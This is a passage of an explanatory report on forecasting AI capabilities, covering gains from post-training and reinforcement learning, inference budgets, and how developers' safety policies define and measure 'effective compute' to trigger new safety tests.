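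Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They compared published scores, which often gave them only a lower bound. For example, Toolformer is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, and GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20. These are some of their estimates:

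| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost (share of training compute) | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| An agent program (LATS) | over 10 on HumanEval | none | about 80 times |
| A second model picks the best of 100 solutions | over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
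| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science text | about 5 on science, over 67 on maths | 10% | unchanged |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tasks | 0.31% | unchanged |

Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% as much compute as the original training. These figures are for models from 2023 and earlier. Current models already include many of these techniques, so a forecaster can't multiply the gains together and apply them to the next model. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* tried to predict how much more such techniques would add and concluded that the data were insufficient, partly because little is known about how well the techniques combine.

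More recently, Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to score for OpenAI's GPT models, and used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, a reasoning model. On GPQA, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across several pairs of models and three benchmarks, the multiple ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain. It had few data points and had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from.

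The gain also varies a lot between tasks. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked. Maths and programming probably benefit most because a computer can check the answers, which makes them easy to train on. A developer worried about hacking therefore needs to estimate the gain on hacking tasks, rather than rely on a gain of 10 measured on maths competitions.

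### A scaling curve for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning used to be a small part of total training compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used about 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, and that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its successor, o3. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues try to make the results of reinforcement learning as predictable as pre-training loss.

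They trained models on maths problems, with a reward for each correct final answer, and regularly measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems kept out of training. The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, measured in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour), and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the curve approaches with unlimited compute. The other two constants describe efficiency. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

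The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours to train a model with 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours, excluding the earliest part, predicted a ceiling of 64.5% for the pass rate, which levelled off near 65%. Three repeats of a smaller run suggested an error margin of about 2 points for the ceiling. A power law, the usual choice for pre-training, predicted a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the same data.

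The forecast was accurate, but it was not a very hard test. With the published constants (C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70), the model had already made 93% of its total gain after 50,000 hours, and the curve predicted 98% after 100,000. The second half of the run could therefore add at most about 3 percentage points to the score, so guessing no change would also have come close. The developer also had to use half the compute before making the forecast, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

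A fitted ceiling applies only to one model and one training recipe. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A larger model had a ceiling of 71% and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Short experiments can also be misleading. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens per problem instead of 14,000 raised the ceiling from 61% to 64.5%, but the gains came much more slowly. According to the formula, after 4,000 GPU-hours the model with short answers had made 70% of its total gain and the one with long answers only 12%.

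The curve also assumes that training stays stable. The team's original recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of the model's answers were reaching the length limit.

### Tasks unlike the training tasks

Khatri and colleagues drew their 1,000 held-out test problems from the same collection as the training problems, as researchers do when they study pre-training loss. They left open how well the forecasts would carry over to other tasks. Scores on an outside maths competition also rose during training, but in runs with small batches they stopped improving early while the pass rate on the held-out problems continued to rise.

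Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the forecasts on other tasks. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems and another on maths and coding problems. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The forecasts were reliable for maths and for the average over all benchmarks, but much less reliable for coding and planning.

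Over the first 200 steps, the S-shaped curve was often almost indistinguishable from a straight line on a logarithmic scale of compute, which has no ceiling. After that, the maths-only model stayed closer to the straight line, while the other model levelled off as the S-curve predicted. A forecaster at step 200 couldn't have known which curve each model would follow. Reinforcement learning can also make a model worse at tasks outside its training. Training on the same maths problems moved the scores of a Qwen model and a Gemma model in opposite directions on many of these tasks.

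The closest attempt to forecast the result of reinforcement learning before pre-training begins used chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pre-trained small models on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, the pre-training loss predicted the final score well, and models with more pre-training improved faster. The team found a similar pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters that it trained on maths text. In principle, a developer could forecast the pre-training loss and use it to predict the score after reinforcement learning, but nobody has published such a forecast for a large general model.

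Shen and colleagues used a straight line because their runs were too short to show a ceiling. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits the S-shaped curve but treats the ceiling only as an additional metric, since nobody can observe what unlimited training would achieve.

The longest extrapolation is in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which reports accurate predictions for runs with up to 100 times more compute, using agents that play two simple video games. The agents' Elo rating, a measure of relative strength borrowed from chess, was much more predictable than their average game score. Among the large developers, Meta claims "smooth, predictable gains" from reinforcement learning in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). Its curves show steady improvement on tasks kept out of training, but Meta published them only with the finished model.

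### The inference budget

Inference compute is the compute used to run a trained model. With the same weights, a model can score very differently depending on how many tokens it may write, how many attempts it gets and which tools it can use. A forecast of "40% on the hacking test" is therefore incomplete without these conditions.

*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open 32-billion-parameter models on 60 problems from AIME, a maths competition, raising the limit on their reasoning from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500. At 500 tokens, the models solved 28.2% and 24.8% of the problems. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because each problem accounts for 1.7 percentage points of the score.

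The inference budgets typically used to test leading models may be too small. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared the typical budget for each benchmark with the budget at which scores stop rising. It concludes that small budgets can hide abilities that appear only at larger ones, and that this problem may grow as models improve.

More compute doesn't always help. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, found no improvement when GPT-5.6 Terra ran at a higher reasoning effort, but this was a weak test because the model used only 12% more tokens. Taking a majority vote across three runs used three times as much compute and added 0.5 points. Picking the best of the three runs using the answer key added 4.5 points.

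The last result is relevant to hacking because an intruder, unlike a user with an ordinary question, usually finds out which attempt has worked.

An average score is not enough to predict how a model will perform over many attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task, Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model succeeded in 3.8% of single attempts before reinforcement learning. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem, it solved 34% of them, whereas it would have solved virtually all of them if they had been equally hard. Training on maths then raised the single-attempt rate to 9.9% and the rate for 1,024 attempts to 51%. On many other tasks, especially in maths, training raised the single-attempt rate but lowered the rate for many attempts. A developer that wants to know what a persistent attacker could achieve therefore has to forecast the rate for many attempts separately.

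Reinforcement learning can also change how many tokens a model needs. Meta rewarded Muse Spark for correct answers and penalised it for long reasoning. On AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and later used more again as its score rose further. A curve of score against tokens can therefore become outdated during a single training run.

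### Rules that count only training compute

When OpenAI revised its safety policy in April 2025, it said that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often and "sometimes without major new training runs". *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) concludes that OpenAI's evaluations have to keep up with this faster pace.

A rule that counts only training compute would miss many of these improvements. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 20% for reasoning training. The total is 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, below a threshold of 10^25. If the reasoning training gives a compute-equivalent gain of 10, the model would perform on maths and science like one trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and no reasoning training, which is well above the threshold.

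Total training compute can fall from one model to the next. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse this. If OpenAI had promised new tests only after a fourfold increase in training compute, with no requirement to retest after a set time, it could have tested GPT-4.5 and then released GPT-5 without testing it.

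Counting all reinforcement learning compute would help, especially as its share grows, but it would still leave out inference compute, which users can increase after release without further training. Other people can also improve a released model through fine-tuning and agent programs, which cost little compared with the original training run. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest starting protective measures at a lower level of ability than the one currently considered dangerous.

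## What effective compute means

Effective compute is the training compute that a fixed reference method would need to match a model's performance. It is meant to express both training compute and better methods in one unit.

Let f(C) be the performance that the reference method reaches with training compute C. A model with performance P then has

effective compute = f⁻¹(P)

where f⁻¹ is the same curve read backwards, from performance to compute.

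The three invented runs that gave a loss forecast earlier can serve as an example. Their law was L = 1.70 + 877·C^(−0.155), and read backwards it is

C = (877/(L − 1.70))^(1/0.155)

The law gives a loss of 1.94 at 10^23 FLOP and 1.87 at 10^24. Suppose the developer finds a better recipe and uses it to train a model that reaches 1.87 with 10^23 FLOP. The model's training compute is 10^23 FLOP, but its effective compute is 10^24, because the old recipe would have needed that much to reach that loss. The new recipe's compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of effective compute to training compute, which is 10.

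A model's effective compute depends on which reference method and performance measure the developer chooses. Heim and Koessler therefore call it a relative metric, and they note that it is harder to measure than training compute. It can also be measured only later, because a developer can only forecast it until there is a model to test.

### FLOP, money and scores

The idea of effective compute is older than the safety policies that use it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. This estimate multiplies a 300,000-fold increase in training compute by a 25-fold gain from better methods.

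They also distinguished efficiency from cost. For one image-recognition target, they found that better methods had cut the number of operations needed by a factor of ten. Entrants in a public contest with the same target cut the cost of reaching it from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Some of that saving came from cheaper cloud computing and better use of the chips, neither of which changes a model's effective compute.

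Effective compute resembles a capability score because it ranks models in the same order as the underlying score. Converting the score to effective compute adds a scale on which "four times" is meaningful. Rises from 60% to 70% and from 85% to 95% on a test are both ten points, but the reference method might need three times the compute for the first and fifty times for the second.

This conversion is unreliable where the curve is nearly flat. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, reached 79.1% accuracy after 90 passes through its training images, but had already reached 78.8% after 62. Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019 the best method needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet's full training. If AlexNet's developers had stopped after 62 passes, the figure would have been 30. A 0.3-point difference in accuracy therefore changes the estimated gain by about a third.

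### What developers have meant by it

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) promised new safety tests each time effective compute grew fourfold. It defined effective compute as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without any improvements in pre-training or fine-tuning techniques. It planned to track this with a measure of capability, such as loss on a test set.

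The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* defined effective compute more exactly. Effective compute increases K-fold when a pre-trained model improves on relevant tasks as much as the baseline model would have with K times the training compute. Anthropic planned to measure this improvement on a weighted combination of datasets related to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. It measured gains from fine-tuning and elicitation in calendar time instead, because it had no metric for them. The 2025 version kept this wording. In both versions, Anthropic called the measurement of effective compute an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

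The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2024, describes effective compute as a measure of performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute. A developer could read this as a formula and calculate effective compute from those four inputs before training. The result would not account for a model that turned out better than the inputs suggested.

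Google added that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds very roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times larger, but cautioned that effective compute and model size have no direct relationship. The upper figure fits the rule of Hoffmann and colleagues that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, since six times the compute then makes each √6, or about 2.45, times larger. This holds only if the whole increase comes from compute, because a better training recipe can raise effective compute sixfold without making the model any larger.

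OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) uses the term "effective compute" without defining it. OpenAI promised evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a "major algorithmic breakthrough". If effective compute already included better algorithms, a large enough breakthrough would have triggered an evaluation anyway. OpenAI may have listed breakthroughs separately as a precaution, or it may have used "effective compute" to mean something closer to plain training compute.

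These differences can change the estimate of a single model's effective compute. Suppose a developer keeps the size and pre-training compute of its last model, adds more code to the data, and then gives the new model reasoning training. In this invented example, the loss on general text falls only as much as it would with 1.5 times the compute. On coding and science, the new model improves as if it had used 5 times the compute before reasoning training, and 30 times after it.

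| Reading of "effective compute" | Increase over the last model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 wording, tracked by loss on general text | 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 wording | 5 times |
| Anthropic's 2023 wording taken literally, judged on coding and science | 30 times |

If new tests are required after each fourfold increase in effective compute, a developer tracking general loss would not have to run them, but a developer using either of the other interpretations would. Anthropic also promised tests after a set number of months, so the choice of interpretation could delay its tests but not cancel them. A developer who used model size as a shortcut would measure no increase. OpenAI did not define its term, so the term could mean any of these figures.

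### From 9 to 81

Anthropic also uses effective compute to describe how fast AI is progressing. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) includes a capability threshold for AI that automates research in important fields, starting with AI itself. A model can reach this threshold if AI is progressing twice as fast as before and automation is a plausible cause.

Anthropic uses an example to explain what "double" the rate of progress means. If compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the "effective scaleup" is 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, one year brings as much progress as two normal years, so the effective scaleup is 9 × 9 = 81.

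Doubling the rate therefore means squaring the yearly factor, from 9 to 81, not doubling it to 18. If compute still grew only threefold, better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of efficiency gains in one. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress.

The 2025 version had a similar threshold with much larger numbers. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, combining yearly gains of 4.2-fold in compute, 2.8-fold in algorithmic efficiency and 3-fold from post-training. Doubling the rate of progress means squaring the yearly growth, which gives 1,225-fold, and Anthropic rounded this to about 1,000. The algorithmic figure matches *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the compute needed for a given performance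 halved roughly every eight months. The post-training figure was an informal estimate, and without it normal growth would be about 12-fold a year and the doubled rate about 140-fold.

In one document, Anthropic excluded post-training from effective compute when deciding whether to retest a model, but included it when measuring the speed of progress.

Multiplying the gains from separate improvements can exaggerate their combined effect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports an experiment that combined several improvements to language models. Multiplying their separate gains predicted a total gain of a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was a factor of 7.9.

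### A model better at code but not at biology

Suppose a new model improves at code as much as it would with 16 times the compute, but doesn't improve at biology. A developer that averages the two on a logarithmic scale with equal weights gets a fourfold increase in effective compute (√16). With three quarters of the weight on biology, the developer gets a twofold increase (16^(1/4)).

Both averages understate the gain in code and overstate the gain in biology. If new tests are due after every fourfold increase in effective compute, the weights used in the average could alone determine whether that point has been reached. A developer can avoid this by calculating a separate figure for each subject and running the tests as soon as any of them passes the limit. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked risk levels separately for cybersecurity, biological weapons and other dangers because abilities in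 different fields may improve at different rates, but it did not separate effective compute in the same way.

### A distilled model

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. Suppose the student is trained with 10^22 FLOP and performs as well as a reference model trained with 10^24 FLOP. Its effective compute is 10^24 FLOP, because the definition depends only on performance. This is the useful figure for safety, since a student that can break into a network is dangerous however it learned to do so.

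The student's compute-equivalent gain of 100 is misleading, though, because the student needed the teacher, whose training may have used far more than 10^24 FLOP. The synthetic text used to train the Phi models raised the same problem. A forecaster who attributed the gain to a better training method, and applied it to a large new model with no stronger teacher to learn from, would greatly overestimate the new model's capabilities.

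A student may also have learned only what the teacher's outputs demonstrated. If those outputs were mostly about code, the student's effective compute could be 10^24 FLOP on code, but on biology it could be close to the 10^22 FLOP actually used to train it.

### Performance the reference never reaches

The invented loss law has a floor of 1.70, so the reference method could not reach a loss of 1.69 with any amount of compute. If a model trained with a better recipe reaches 1.69, f⁻¹ is undefined at that loss, and so is the model's effective compute.

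The figures become useless before that point. A model with a loss of 1.72 has an effective compute of about 10^29.9 FLOP, and one with a loss of 1.71 has about 10^31.9. An improvement of 0.01 nats appears as a nearly 90-fold increase in effective compute, and an error of 0.01 in the estimated floor could change the figure by as much.

Task scores have the same problem at the high end. If the reference were Khatri and colleagues' smaller model, which levelled off near 65%, a score of 70% would not correspond to any amount of reinforcement learning compute.

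A score at the bottom of the curve can match many amounts of compute. If the reference method scores zero on a hacking test at every scale up to 10^24 FLOP, a new model that scores zero could have any effective compute up to that level. A score can also match two or more amounts of compute where scores fall and then rise again with scale.

A developer applying a testing rule could treat a missing value as infinite and run the tests immediately. That works for one model, but if the next model also exceeds the ceiling, the developer can't tell whether effective compute has grown fourfold between them, and needs a newer reference method or a harder test.

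*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, mentions a related weakness. Research may reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than it produces new ones, and effective compute doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of progress. *GATE* uses the concept anyway, as a useful enough simplification.

### Two choices of reference method

Changing the reference method can change how much a model seems to have improved. Suppose two methods follow the usual loss law with the same floor, but with exponents of 0.155 and 0.10. An improvement that would take four times the compute with the better method would take 4^(0.155/0.10), or 8.6 times, with the worse one. The same new model would then be just at a fourfold checkpoint if measured against the better method, but far past it if measured against the worse one.

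*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured such a difference between a modern transformer and an LSTM, a kind of network that transformers replaced in language modelling. With the irreducible part of the loss subtracted, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Between those two losses, effective compute therefore grows by a factor 3.7 times larger when the reference is the LSTM rather than the transformer.

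Suppose a developer trains the same transformer every year with more compute. If that transformer is the baseline, effective compute grows only because the developer uses more compute, and its methods show no progress. If the baseline is an LSTM instead, the same methods seem to improve every year, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with scale.

The choice of reference method matters less when the methods are similar. When the researchers removed the main improvements to transformers since 2017, the loss still fell with compute at almost the same exponent. The older design needed more compute at every scale, but by a roughly constant factor, which cancels out when a developer compares one model with the next. These experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so any figure for today's largest models is an extrapolation. A developer can limit the problem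 by choosing a recent reference method, but each time it changes the reference, it must recalculate the effective compute of its earlier models before comparing them with new ones.

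## Ways to measure effective compute

A developer can count the chips and hours it uses in training, but it has to estimate effective compute. There are four main ways to do this, and some need information that only the developer has.

| Method | What it needs | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply training compute by an estimated gain from better methods | The training compute and an estimate of the gain | Anyone who can estimate the compute |
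| Remove improvements one by one and retrain | The full recipe and chips for many training runs | The developer; outsiders only for published recipes |
| Read a loss curve backwards | Reference runs, a fixed test text and the model's probability for each token | The developer or an auditor with access; outsiders only for models with public weights |
| Read a task score or a combined index backwards | Test scores and a curve that relates them to compute | The developer or an auditor before release; outsiders afterwards |

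### Multiplying by a yearly gain

If a developer's new model comes a year after its last one and uses twice the training compute, and training methods become three times as efficient each year, effective compute has grown sixfold (2 × 3). The developer can calculate this before the run starts, and an outsider can calculate it from a public estimate of the training compute.

The yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is the weak point. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain in image recognition over seven years is about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* fitted a formula to hundreds of published models from 2012 to 2023 and found a gain of somewhat under threefold a year.

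Two estimates from December 2025 are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) compared models' training compute with an index of their general ability and estimated a sixfold gain a year, with a range of 1 to 50. MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, drew a line through the models that used training compute most efficiently and estimated a 16- to 60-fold gain a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

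For the developer above, these estimates give very different results:

| Estimate | What it measured | Yearly gain | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 3.4 times |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3 | about 6 times |
| Ho and colleagues | An index of many benchmarks | 6 (1 to 50) | 12 times (2 to 100) |
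| MIRI | Models from 2023–2025, including post-training | 16 to 60 | 32 to 120 times |

If the developer has promised new tests after a fourfold growth in effective compute, it would not have to run them yet under the lowest estimate, but they would be long overdue under the highest.

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. The 2024 estimate for language models covers pre-training, while MIRI's includes post-training, which can by itself be worth a lot of compute for reasoning models. Some of the performance gained from post-training comes from letting the model write more before it answers. This moves compute from training to use, so it isn't purely a gain in efficiency.

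Estimates also depend on which models are included. MIRI measures "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly compute requirements fall for a level of capability that has already been reached. Distilled models can reach such a level with very little compute, but Ho and colleagues left them out. Their sixfold estimate comes from the most capable models of each period. When they instead used the models with the most efficient methods, regardless of overall ability, the estimate rose to ninefold, with a range from 3 to 40.

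The statistics are fragile too. Ho and colleagues assume that ability follows

ability = k·ln(C) + b

where C is training compute, k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. They first estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within each family share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. They then calculated b for the leading models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The average k was 0.168, so the yearly gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

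Each family had only four models, and k varied between families. It was 0.20 for LLaMA 2, which gives a yearly gain of about 4, and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, which gives about 20. The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but could not explain it, so they kept it in the average.

The older estimate has a similar problem. Compute and methods improved together for years, so it is hard to tell from published models how much each contributed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites Whitfill (2025), who argues that correcting for this could shrink the estimated progress by about a factor of ten. Over 11 years, though, a tenfold cut in the total lowers the yearly gain by only about a fifth.

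Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. If so, a developer that trains its new model on last year's data shouldn't assume it has made the whole yearly gain. All these estimates measure progress across many developers, so they can't show what one developer changed in one recipe.

### Removing improvements one at a time

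A developer can measure its own progress with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a training recipe to see how much it contributed. The developer replaces one new component with the old version, trains the model until it reaches a fixed loss, and records how much compute this took. If the full recipe needs 10^19 FLOP and the recipe without the new component needs 1.5 × 10^19, the component multiplies effective compute by 1.5.

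*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured how much several of the main changes to language models increased effective compute. These included changes to how a model represents word order and to the procedure that adjusts its weights. Most increased it by less than a factor of 2, and different learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. All the changes together gave less than a factor of 10. Other published improvements might add up to another factor of 10, for a total below 100. But *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated a total gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023.

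Ablations can miss a large part of the gain. The researchers could not cleanly test mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the model processes each token, so they took a factor of 2 from other studies. They left tokenizers and data selection out of their totals because the published estimates (1.68 for tokenizers and up to 3 for data) were too uncertain. If Epoch AI is right about data, leaving out data selection could be a serious omission.

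Multiplying the separate gains can also overstate their combined effect, as in the earlier example of 21.7 against 7.9. A developer can avoid this by training one model with the full old recipe and another with the full new one to the same loss. But full-size comparisons take too much compute to run many of them. Removing ten improvements, one at a time, from a run of 10^25 FLOP would take at least another 10^26 FLOP if each one helped. Developers therefore have to run ablations on small models and assume that the gains stay the same in large ones.

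### Gains that grow with scale

This assumption may be badly wrong for the most important improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with compute, reaching about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. Extrapolating to 2023, the paper accounted for a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and Hoffmann and colleagues' better division of compute between model size and training text contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

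A simple formula shows how this can mislead a developer. Suppose an improvement changes effective compute to

C_eff = C₀·(C/C₀)^1.1

where C is training compute and C₀ is the amount at which the developer first tested the improvement. The gain is C_eff/C, or (C/C₀)^0.1:

| Training compute | Gain |
|---|---|
| C₀ | 1 (no gain) |
| 100 times C₀ | 1.6 |
| 10^4 times C₀ | 2.5 |
| 10^6 times C₀ | 4 |

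The improvement appears to have no benefit in the small experiment, but in a run a million times larger it has the same effect as quadrupling the training compute. Even if the developer has already adopted it, each further fourfold increase in training compute multiplies effective compute by 4^1.1, or about 4.6.

Researchers disagree about how common such improvements are. *Algorithmic progress in language models* considered formulas in which scaling exponents improve over time, but the data suggested the effect was negligible. The newer experiments agree for most changes to the transformer since 2017, but not for the switch from the LSTM to the transformer. The older study may have attributed gains to the passage of time that actually came from growing compute, since the compute of notable models rose about fourfold every year. However, the newer paper's factor of 352 is an extrapolation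 from very small models.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review that reached a similar conclusion, that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Small ablations are therefore most likely to underestimate the improvements that matter most.

### Reading a loss curve backwards

A developer can measure effective compute without listing improvements by solving the reference method's loss curve, L = E + a·C^(−b), for the compute C that matches the new model's loss, as in the earlier example of the better recipe.

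The calculation greatly magnifies small errors. For an error of ΔL in the loss, the error in the logarithm of compute is approximately

error in ln C = ΔL / (b(L − E))

Suppose b is 0.15 and the loss is 0.2 nats above the floor, E. If the developer's loss figure is off by 0.01 nats, the developer would misstate effective compute by a factor of about e^(0.01/(0.15 × 0.2)) = e^0.33, or 1.4.

Measurement error matters because the changes in loss that the developer wants to detect are small. Fourfold growth in effective compute would lower the loss from 0.2 to 0.162 nats above the floor, a drop of 0.038. An error of 0.01 in the second measurement would make that growth look like 2.7-fold or 6.1-fold growth, depending on the direction of the error.

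Errors of 0.01 nats are common. Repeated runs of the same recipe in Bryant and Liu's data typically differed by 0.027 nats, which would change the effective compute estimate by a factor of about 2.5. Fitting a reference curve to many runs averages out some of this noise, and large runs may vary less. But the same error distorts the estimate more as models improve. Once the loss is only 0.1 nats above the floor, an error of 0.01 nats misstates effective compute by a factor of 1.9.

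The floor itself is uncertain. In the same example, if the developer puts E too low by 0.05 and leaves b unchanged, fourfold growth looks like threefold. If it puts E too high by 0.05, the growth looks like 6.8-fold. (The original and corrected fits of the Chinchilla law differ by 0.13 in E, though their exponents differ too, which can offset part of the error.)

The method also requires testing every model on the same text, none of which can have leaked into the training data. A new tokenizer changes the number of tokens in the text, so the developer has to convert the loss to an average per character or byte. Post-training causes more trouble because it can make a model much better at solving problems while making it no better, or even worse, at predicting ordinary web text. The method therefore works best on a model that has had only pre-training, which outsiders usually can't access.

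### Reading a task score backwards

Task scores can reflect post-training, and they are closer to what people worry about. The developer can use the reference method's curve of score against compute in the same way, to find how much compute that method would need to reach the model's score.

In the earlier hacking example, the log-odds of success rose by 0.8 for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, fourfold growth in compute raises a success rate of 50% to 62%, but raises 95% only to 97%. On a test with 500 problems, chance typically moves a score near 50% by about 2 percentage points, which throws off the estimate of compute by a factor of 1.3. A score near 95% typically moves by only 1 point, but this throws off the estimate by a factor of 1.8.

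As models approach the maximum score on a test, the developer needs a harder one. To compare new models with old ones, the developer also has to find out how scores on the two tests correspond.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index connects many tests in this way. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale of general ability. Ho and colleagues describe the method, which they fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model an ability A, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s. The predicted score is

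score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If its ability is 2.0, the difficulty 1.5 and the slope 2, it should score 73%. A computer program adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Two models that have never been run on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models have been run on both benchmarks.

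The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set the difficulty of one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. (Epoch AI publishes the index with larger numbers.)

To turn a rise in the index into growth in effective compute, a developer needs k, the benefit of more compute from the earlier formula. The growth is e^(rise/k). The three values below are those of LLaMA 2, the average of the three families, and LLaMA 3.1:

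| Change | k = 0.20 | k = 0.168 | k = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 2.3 times | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 190 times | 520 times | 6,300 times |

A rule requiring tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute would have applied to GPT-4o only at the lowest value of k. The index may measure the difference between the models fairly well, but converting that difference to compute is very uncertain.

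### Could the index replace effective compute?

A developer could skip the conversion to effective compute and promise new tests after a fixed rise in the index. The index would include gains from post-training, and outsiders could check the figure once the model was public. But the developer would lose the link with training compute, which lets it estimate how capable the next model might be before training it.

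An index score is harder to interpret than "four times the compute". Epoch AI calls it "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into an expected score on each benchmark. Ho and colleagues compared the index with METR's time horizons and found that the two were closely related, with an R² of 0.85. A rise of 0.1 on their scale corresponds to a time horizon about 1.4 times as long.

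One number can't represent every ability, which is the more serious problem for safety. Anthropic's Claude models did better on real software bugs than the index predicted and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives a more extreme example. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles but are close to guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can rank people and models correctly on both, so the post uses four scales.

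The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same. Their collection probably leans towards maths and reasoning, so a model could become much better at hacking with only a small rise in the index.

As with effective compute, a separate index for each dangerous ability would be a better trigger for tests. But each index would need scores from many models on several benchmarks, all run under comparable conditions. The hardest benchmarks would be the most difficult to place on the scale, because the method tends to overestimate a benchmark's difficulty when few models do well on it.

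### Anthropic's index and the pace of progress

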